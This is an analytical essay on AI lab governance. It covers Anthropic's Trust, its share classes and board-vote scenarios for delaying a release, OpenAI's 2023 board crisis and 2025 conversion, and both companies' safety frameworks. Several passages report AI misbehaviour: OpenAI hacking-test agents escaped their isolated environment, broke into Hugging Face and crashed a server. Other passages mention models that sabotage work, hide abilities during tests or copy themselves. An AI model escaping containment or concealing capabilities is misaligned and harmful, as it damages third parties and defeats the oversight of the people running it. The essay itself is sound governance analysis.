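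The other vacancy had opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had also co-led California's working group on advanced AI models, and Shah had said that the Trust needed his background in law and international affairs. There's no sign that he did anything improper, but his move reveals a gap in the Trust's design. Although trustees hold no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, the executives they oversee can later offer them a job.

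### The board after the listing

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it divided its voting rights among five classes of stock, as set out in the S-1 it filed that October.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
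| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Founder LLC decides by majority, with one vote per remaining founder. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F share, which controls the election of every director outside Class T. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasted the arrangement with SpaceX, where the listing concentrated power in Musk alone. Dario Amodei needs three other members to agree with him, though the seven have worked as a group since they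 left OpenAI.

Accounts conflict on how many of the seven board seats the Trust fills. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that it fills four. The Associated Press story in Boston 25 News, written after the public filing, said three. Stockholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the AP expects the founders to control that committee.

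The filing's wording and the dates largely reconcile the Bilanz and AP accounts. Bilanz's figure matches the September charter, under which the Trust elected four directors outright. Anthropic stated on the cover page of the S-1 that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who will make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. A majority of seven is at least four, so there are still four Class T seats, and the word "generally" allows for the exception that the AP describes. On this reading, the Trust chooses three directors alone and shares control over the fourth seat, where it can block a candidate but cannot seat one whom the founders reject.

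Authorised seats include empty ones. The Trust controlled a majority of authorised seats throughout the summer of 2026, although its directors held only half of the filled seats.

Companies on the Nasdaq normally need independent directors to handle nominations. A Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating committee. The Trust needs that committee's consent to obtain a board majority, yet its right to a majority is what allowed a founder to join the committee. The Trust is in a stronger position on the safety and risk committee, since it elected both members named in the October filing, Narasimhan and Liddell.

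The listing also seems to have settled who can override the Trust. The override was meant to protect investors from the trustees, but Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can exercise it together. That would explain why Anthropic gave employees a class of stock with votes on a few matters and no economic value. Stein-Perlman had worried about the influence of big business partners such as Amazon and Google, but they will have little say if they hold Class N stock.

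It's hard to know whether Anthropic's staff would support weakening the Trust. Some joined because of the mission and might refuse, especially over a safety dispute. Others might support it because a delayed release would reduce the value of their shares. Almost all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023.

The founders' advantage is meant to end once most of them have left and the Class F share has disappeared. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but it may have to wait for directors' terms to end before replacing them. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove such directors only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and a disagreement over a release would hardly qualify. Anthropic could write a different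 rule for the Trust into its charter.

### Counting a vote on a delay

Suppose the safety team finds that a new model sometimes helps amateurs with dangerous biology, but cannot say how often. Suppose also that the trustees want to delay the release by three months, while Dario Amodei wants to release the model in two weeks.

The trustees first have to learn about the dispute. According to loops, the charter required Anthropic to tell them in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice for a sale of shares with half or more of the votes. Selling customers access to a model that stays on computers under Anthropic's control probably doesn't count as a "transfer". Beyond any notice promised in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees may depend on executives, directors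 or worried employees to tell them about an ordinary release.

The trustees can advise management to delay a release, which Kahn describes as part of their role on major decisions. If Amodei disagrees, they cannot vote to overrule him. Bilanz wrote that the Trust can block important decisions, but under the arrangements Anthropic has described, it can do so only through directors. A director would have to ask the board to order the delay. Directors chosen by the Trust must still decide for themselves, because they have the same duty as the other directors to balance the public benefit against stockholders' returns.

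The table assumes that the three directors elected by stockholders back management, which is likely as long as the founders control those elections.

| What happens in the other four seats | For delay | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four directors want the delay | 4 | 3 | The board orders the delay |
| The shared seat is empty and the other three want the delay | 3 | 3 | The release goes ahead |
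| The director in the shared seat backs management | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead, and the Trust can't remove that director alone |
| One of the three directors the Trust elects alone backs management | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead unless the Trust replaces that director in time |
| The Trust removes that director but has no successor | 3 | 3 | The release goes ahead |
| The Trust seats a successor who wants the delay | 4 | 3 | The board orders the delay |

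A tied board vote on stopping a release helps management even without the chief executive's casting vote, because executives already have the authority to release models and a motion to stop them needs a majority. The casting vote matters more when management needs the board's approval, such as for a new share issue. The September charter included the casting vote, which would strengthen management further if Anthropic kept it after the listing.

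In theory, the trustees could remove a director quickly, because they vote their single share as a unit and Delaware law lets stockholders act in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. But removal alone only turns a 3–4 defeat into a 3–3 tie, as the table shows. The trustees also need a qualified successor who is willing to join the board during a dispute and vote against the chief executive within days. Their record suggests that finding one would take several months. They could shorten the search by keeping a candidate in reserve, though no public account mentions one.

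Dismissing Amodei would take the same four votes. The trustees could threaten to dismiss him, but the threat would be weak unless the director in the shared seat supported them. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the AP that the Trust would have to go through the effort of removing directors and that its members "may not be able to remove a majority". If the trustees got four votes, the founders could still ask employees to join them in overruling the Trust.

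Trustees who lost the vote could resign publicly. If Bernanke resigned over a safety dispute, it would make international news, and executives would have to explain it to customers, staff and regulators. The prospect of this could persuade executives to accept a short delay before any vote. But each trustee could resign only once, and the remaining trustees would choose the successor.

The vote count is very different when the founders want to delay a release. If Amodei accepted the safety team's advice and investors were furious about the lost sales, the founders' directors and the Trust's directors would agree, and the public stockholders could not vote any of them out. The structure therefore protects cautious managers from investors far better than it protects the public from managers who are not cautious. When the chief executive has rejected a safety researcher's warning, the outcome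 depends on the director in the shared seat.

### Whether the Trust is powerless

Before Anthropic announced the election of Kreps, Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch that the Trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule the trustees, he wrote, but nobody could tell how easily without knowing the size of the required majority. Amazon and Google might together hold enough stock to make it easy. Even if the stockholders never acted, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid upsetting them. He also took the secrecy about the percentages as evidence that they looked bad, since he could hardly imagine another reason to withhold them.

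Several readers disagreed. One replied that "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because an institution with constrained powers still has powers. This reader thought the word would fit only if investors could trivially stop the Trust from doing its job, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding details because they showed that the Trust was powerful, which could have alarmed investors who had just watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive.

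Stein-Perlman read the charter a few weeks later and was only slightly reassured. He called the thresholds that applied until November 2025 "pretty low", couldn't judge the later ones without knowing who controlled the stock, and wrote that his concerns all still stood in some form. In a later comment, after trying to work out who held the voting shares, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". Someone independent of Anthropic also told him that the company's and stockholders' right to enforce the trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he hadn't verified this. He continued to ask Anthropic to publish the agreement, but by then he was more worried about the empty seats.

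His original fear now looks less pressing, because ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders, and the override that Mowshowitz describes belongs to founders and employees. The criticism applies better to the Trust's relationship with management. The Trust has never publicly opposed a release, has had difficulty filling its own seats, and apparently gave up sole control of the fourth one at the listing. It can still appoint three directors, who can demand the safety team's report and question the executives about it, which gives the Trust some influence but not a veto.

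Anthropic has sometimes called the Trust an experiment, which helps explain why it has a failsafe for undoing the trustees' influence. Nobody outside the Trust elects the trustees, who could misjudge a technical question, fall out with each other or pursue their own aims. A company that depends on outside capital would struggle to raise it if five such people could shut the company down and investors had no recourse. The Trust's designers therefore gave the trustees gradual influence over an ordinary board and included the failsafe. Even some of Stein-Perlman's sympathetic readers thought a check on the trustees was reasonable, and mainly objected to giving that power to a few large investors.

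This defence is persuasive for a young company's first attempt, but less so for a company that has told the public it relies on the Trust to balance profit against humanity's interests, and whose models have become much more capable since 2023. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast discussion with the law professor Roberto Tallarita, still presented the structure as an "experiment in corporate governance" in November 2026. Others can learn from such an experiment only if they can see its rules and results.

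In October 2026, shortly before the public filing, three important documents remained unpublished. The trust agreement would show how the Trust can be dissolved and whether there are further rules on choosing trustees. According to loops, the investors' rights agreement probably gave extra powers to the director elected by the preferred stockholders. The third document was a voting agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party. It might oblige the trustees to elect particular people, in which case the Trust could not freely choose who fills some of the seats counted above as its own. Loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust and voting agreements, and thought it might do so as part of the listing.

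## OpenAI's nonprofit control, from the 2023 dismissal of its chief executive to the 2025 conversion

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back five days later. Anthropic's Trust has never publicly tried to overrule Anthropic's chief executive. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI turn its business into a public-benefit corporation on condition that the nonprofit kept control. They also preserved a committee outside the company's own board that can halt a release directly, a power Anthropic's trustees lack. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance. It is still unknown how the committee would fare if executives refused.

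### Five days in November

OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit arm, and only they could elect or remove one another, as Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit arm but had no board seat. Every investor had received a statement that the mission came before profit and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

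The board had six members that month. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at RAND. Dismissing Altman took four votes, which came from Sutskever and the three outside members.

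At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was losing his job and his board seat. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. Brockman resigned in protest the same day.

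Microsoft said publicly that it would work with the new leadership, but by Saturday it, Thrive Capital and other investors were privately pressing the board to reinstate Altman. OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". The director was probably right about the board's legal duty, which was to the nonprofit's mission and not to the company's survival, but the answer can't have reassured people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

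On Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it, together with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team. On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

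Talks went on through Tuesday, and on Wednesday 22 November the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Why legal control was not enough

After Altman and Brockman left the board, four directors remained, and the three outsiders could still outvote Sutskever when he changed sides. They still had legal control of the company, but they gave in because otherwise it would have had hardly any staff.

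Much of OpenAI's value lay in what its employees knew, so the board could lose much of that value if they left over the chief executive's dismissal. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and held a licence to its technology, so employees who moved there could have carried on with similar work. Microsoft's offer to hire them let the 700 employees threaten to leave together. Without it, each would have had to look for a new job, and some would have waited to see what the others did.

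Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that, according to press reports at the time, valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt just as many employees were expecting to cash out. Money probably doesn't explain the whole letter, though. Many of the staff trusted Altman, and the board had given them only one vague sentence explaining why it dismissed him.

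The employees' threat to leave was powerful because the dismissal had put the whole company at risk. A three-month delay to one model would hurt them far less, and it's hard to imagine 700 of them resigning over it. Directors who want to hold back a release are therefore more likely to succeed if they can order the delay without dismissing the chief executive.

### How far safety was the cause

The board's statement did not mention safety. Toner gave a fuller account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, that Altman had not told them he owned the company's startup investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Fried and Reiter also describe a clash between Altman and Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach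 to safety and praised Anthropic's. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino's Fortune article *Harvard Law* (2026).

Others denied that safety was the reason. When Shear took over, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board then commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

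The review deserves some weight because the lawyers saw documents outsiders haven't seen. But the directors who commissioned it had joined under the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers separated distrust from worries about safety.

The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. None of them describes a particular model that the directors wanted to stop and Altman wanted to release. Toner complained that the board could not rely on what Altman told it, including about safety checks. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a model, so they can't oversee a release if they don't believe him. Safety was probably one reason his candour mattered so much to them. The dismissal is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to remove a popular chief executive, but only indirect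 evidence about whether a board can hold back a model.

### What the states made OpenAI agree to

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a PBC with no cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit would keep a "significant" stake but no controlling vote. The Japanese investment group SoftBank had apparently made new funding conditional on removing the cap. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review two months before the proposal, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities with assets in the state, also examined the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the conversion on 28 October.

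After the conversion, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

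The Foundation controls the company through a separate Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N), not through its 26% stake. The Class N stock lets it appoint every director. Other stockholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree. Assuming that votes match ownership, this would take Microsoft and almost half of the shares held by everyone else, and the Foundation could then fill the empty seats with its own choices. Fried and Reiter conclude that the removal power is weak.

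The two states' terms largely overlap. Delaware's appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What the terms leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | The Foundation's board may choose to give up its Class N stock |
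| Safety and security | The company's directors consider only the mission | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count |
| Releases | A Foundation committee can halt them | The contract behind the committee's approval right is unpublished |
| Separate boards | At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | All the others can serve on both |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers meet California's officials every quarter | OpenAI need not tell the states about a coming release |
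| Changes of control or mission | The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before consenting | The terms require notice, but don't expressly require California's approval |

OpenAI's charter forbids its directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they make safety and security decisions, and frees them from liability for following that rule. The rule is stricter than the balancing duty that binds Anthropic's directors.

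But the rule does not always favour caution. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity, and a director may believe that releasing a model early serves that end. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director could approve a risky model for that reason, but not because the company needed the money. Proving which reason had decided the vote would be very hard.

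### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of its own directors hold those seats. After the conversion, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board. Altman sits on both. In July 2026, the Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the two boards. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by employees of the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

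The states had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, filled the seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts two such directors on a board of eleven and calls this the bare minimum.

The overlap between the two boards has advantages. Directors who serve on both learn about the business firsthand, and conflict between the boards is unlikely to paralyse the company. But the same nine people oversee the company's finances and must disregard financial considerations when a question concerns safety. California's modest remedy is to require the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers to train these directors every year in the duties they owe to each board.

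### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September the board removed him from the committee and made Kolter chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and the retired general Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency. Christiano joined them in 2026. If the rest of the membership has not changed, three of the five also sit on the company's board.

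The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and its contract with the company gives it the right to approve actions that concern safety and security. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, would allow it. This discretion is valuable because a written policy covers only the dangers its writers foresaw.

OpenAI's committee can stop a model without a vote of the company's board, so stopping one takes far fewer steps than at Anthropic. But the Foundation's full board delegated this authority to the committee and can presumably take some of it back. The nine directors who sit on both boards could therefore weaken the committee, although the Foundation would have to notify California before any material change.

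The committee's members have other jobs and need help to examine a complicated model. Kolter can attend the company board's meetings and receives the same papers as its directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to support the committee's oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation does not have to accept this division of labour. Under California's terms, it can ask the company for free staff and services, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

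Kolter gave the best public evidence of how the committee uses its power when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions and requests for data had delayed a model before the final review on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI converted in 2025, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit has done so.

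This evidence is still thin because the public doesn't know which two models these were, why the committee objected or what changed during the delays. A company gives up very little by waiting two weeks for a missing test result. Kolter also spoke of requests and described no case in which the committee had ordered a halt against the executives' wishes. He testified before OpenAI's pauses in the second half of 2026, so he can't have been referring to them.

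The events of that summer raise doubts about how much the committee is told. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On 4 July the agents (self-directed models) crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

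Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. The break-in happened during testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The committee's remit does cover development, but its members can step in only if they know about a problem.

Christiano may make the committee harder to reassure. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour it could verify. Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way because OpenAI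 hasn't published the contract or the board resolution that define the committee's powers.

### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, see a danger in giving too much power to "guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually say that guardians give in to commercial pressure and do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. A goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors can't replace guardians who get it wrong. Their mistakes can therefore harm both the investors and the mission.

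The paper's main comparison is with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission. In July 2021, these directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the business that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and according to Gioino, Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli business what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Unilever later moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company. The new owner imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two colleagues, and the remaining independent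 directors resigned.

Fried and Reiter find the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati eventually started competing companies. Fried and Reiter think this may well have made OpenAI less safe. They expect the risk to persist after the conversion because the Foundation's directors are hardly more accountable to investors than the old board was. Fried told Gioino that the current directors would probably not "do anything crazy", but that a structure has to work for decades, with successors nobody can foresee.

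The 2023 investors narrowly avoided disaster. Two years later, the Foundation's 26% was worth $140.2 billion, implying a value of about $540 billion for the whole company, roughly six times the price in the share sale that the dismissal had threatened. The evidence for the claim about safety is mainly that people left. Fried and Reiter allow that the crisis may only have hastened the exits of Sutskever and Murati, and they don't compare OpenAI's safety practices before and after it. They also rely on just two failures, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had lasted two decades before it broke down. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

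They favour a "kill switch", like the stockholders' override in Anthropic's original design for the Trust, which would do little for a safety team. Fried expects guardians under this threat to back off when investors strongly object, but a safety researcher seeking a three-month delay would need them to hold out. The authors accept that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect society, and say they don't know whether society is better off with fully independent guardians at OpenAI. They also warn that guardians at only one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would rush to take the profits those companies gave up.

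Weiss (2026), who studies similar arrangements at AI startups, worries about the opposite weakness, that outsiders with a mission often lack the leverage or expertise to counterbalance founders and investors. The events of November 2023 support this view at least as well as they support Fried and Reiter's. The directors dismissed the chief executive, but the dismissal failed because they did not control the staff, the computing or the money.

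Supporters of mission control reply that without the Foundation, the company's directors would answer only to stockholders, which would be worse. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, and a state can take them to court. Not For Private Gain describes the conversion as a major loss for the public, but treats the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions as the states' most important gain. Toner and McCauley were more pessimistic after their own defeat. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments have to regulate AI.

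### Who can enforce the mission

Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and donated to it, tried to enforce the mission himself. In August 2024, he filed a federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found that he had filed his claims too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS.

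Musk's claims failed because they missed a three-year time limit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission or what a court could have ordered if it had. The verdict gives other donors little encouragement to sue, because they would have to notice a breach early, from outside the company, and Musk's case took 21 months to reach a verdict.

The attorneys general are better placed. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Under the California memorandum, a San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI employees who believed directors were putting revenue ahead of safety would at least know which officials to approach. Anthropic was never a charity and has announced no comparable agreement.

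State officials will not always want to fight OpenAI. California's memorandum emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings, and the Los Angeles Times reported that AI investment had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He is seeking financial compensation and a court order against the practices he considers unlawful, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

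No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations. The claims the Los Angeles Times describes rest on California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, which applies to companies whether or not a nonprofit controls them. A victory for Bonta would therefore do little to show whether the 2025 terms can be enforced. But if Bonta is right about the culture, neither the mission-only rule nor the committee had corrected it in the nine months between the conversion and the attack.

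OpenAI's plans to go public could reopen those terms. Fried told Gioino that if the company's structure lowered its share price, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N stock, and with it the power to appoint the company's directors. Nine of the eleven board members making that decision would also be directors of the company trying to sell its shares. California would probably get 21 days' notice before the board gave up the stock.

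## Written capability thresholds: who applies them and who can rewrite them

Boards and trustees rarely consider individual models. Executives make most release decisions under the company's safety framework, which sets capability thresholds at which the company should add safeguards or halt. A fixed threshold can help a safety team, because a researcher who shows that a model has crossed it doesn't also have to persuade executives that the safeguards are worthwhile. But at both companies, executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they help rewrite the framework. Neither framework gives the safety team a veto. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the closest thing to one, and one of the company's founders took that post in 2024.

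### What the companies test for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise help.

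Another threshold covers AI systems that an organisation relies on so heavily that the systems could plausibly sabotage its work and make a later catastrophe more likely. A model crosses the last threshold, on automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

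OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes two levels of capability. OpenAI must secure a model at the High level before deploying it. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It treats some less understood dangers, such as models that copy themselves or hide their abilities during tests, as research topics for which it is still developing assessments. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

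### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic's internal experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and outside experts usually comment too. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy as a result. The board and the Trust receive the report, the internal comments and the decision afterwards.

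If both signatures are necessary, the officer can stop a release by refusing to sign. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two signatories, and doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity. A founder can probably resist the chief executive more easily than a researcher could. Kaplan also presumably has far more money in the company than a researcher does, and he has worked with Amodei for years.

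The trustees get a direct vote in one situation. Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks, an argument it calls "marginal risk analysis". If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The trustees could then refuse approval without persuading or replacing any director. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the executives do, they could avoid the vote by relying on other reasons.

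The timing also weakens this check. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate risk analysis, but the rule about board and Trust approval mentions only Risk Reports. A model released between two reports might therefore reach customers before the trustees vote.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. These powers could help trustees who lack the expertise to check a test report themselves. Without such a request, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the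 first condition "a very high bar". The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the company has acted. Anthropic says it wants to move towards getting their comments before the board and the Trust review a report.

Safety staff can also bypass the two decision-makers by anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the policy. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports, and at least one director must be able to receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. This process is more useful to a researcher who thinks executives skipped a step than to one who thinks they followed every step and still made a reckless decision, because such a decision wouldn't breach the policy.

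### How OpenAI reaches a decision

At OpenAI, staff report on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are strong enough. The Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and recommends which safeguards to require, and it can also recommend a delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the group as "internal, cross-functional" and made up of company leaders, so the recommendation doesn't come from the safety team alone. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

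OpenAI does not require a safety officer to sign off on a release, though Anthropic apparently does. OpenAI's staff therefore have less formal power than Anthropic's, but its overseers have more. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt any release, whereas Anthropic's trustees vote only when the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Do safety staff hold a veto? |
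| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and reporting | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards | No, but an unfinished report can cause a delay |
| Recommendation | Colleagues, and usually outside experts, comment | The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards or a delay | No |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | The company's leadership decides | Anthropic: yes, if both must agree and the officer counts as safety staff. OpenAI: no |
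| Oversight | The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The Foundation's committee can halt a release | No, these vetoes belong to directors and trustees |
| Exceptions | The company can depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks and reports this | Leadership can accept the remaining risk | No |
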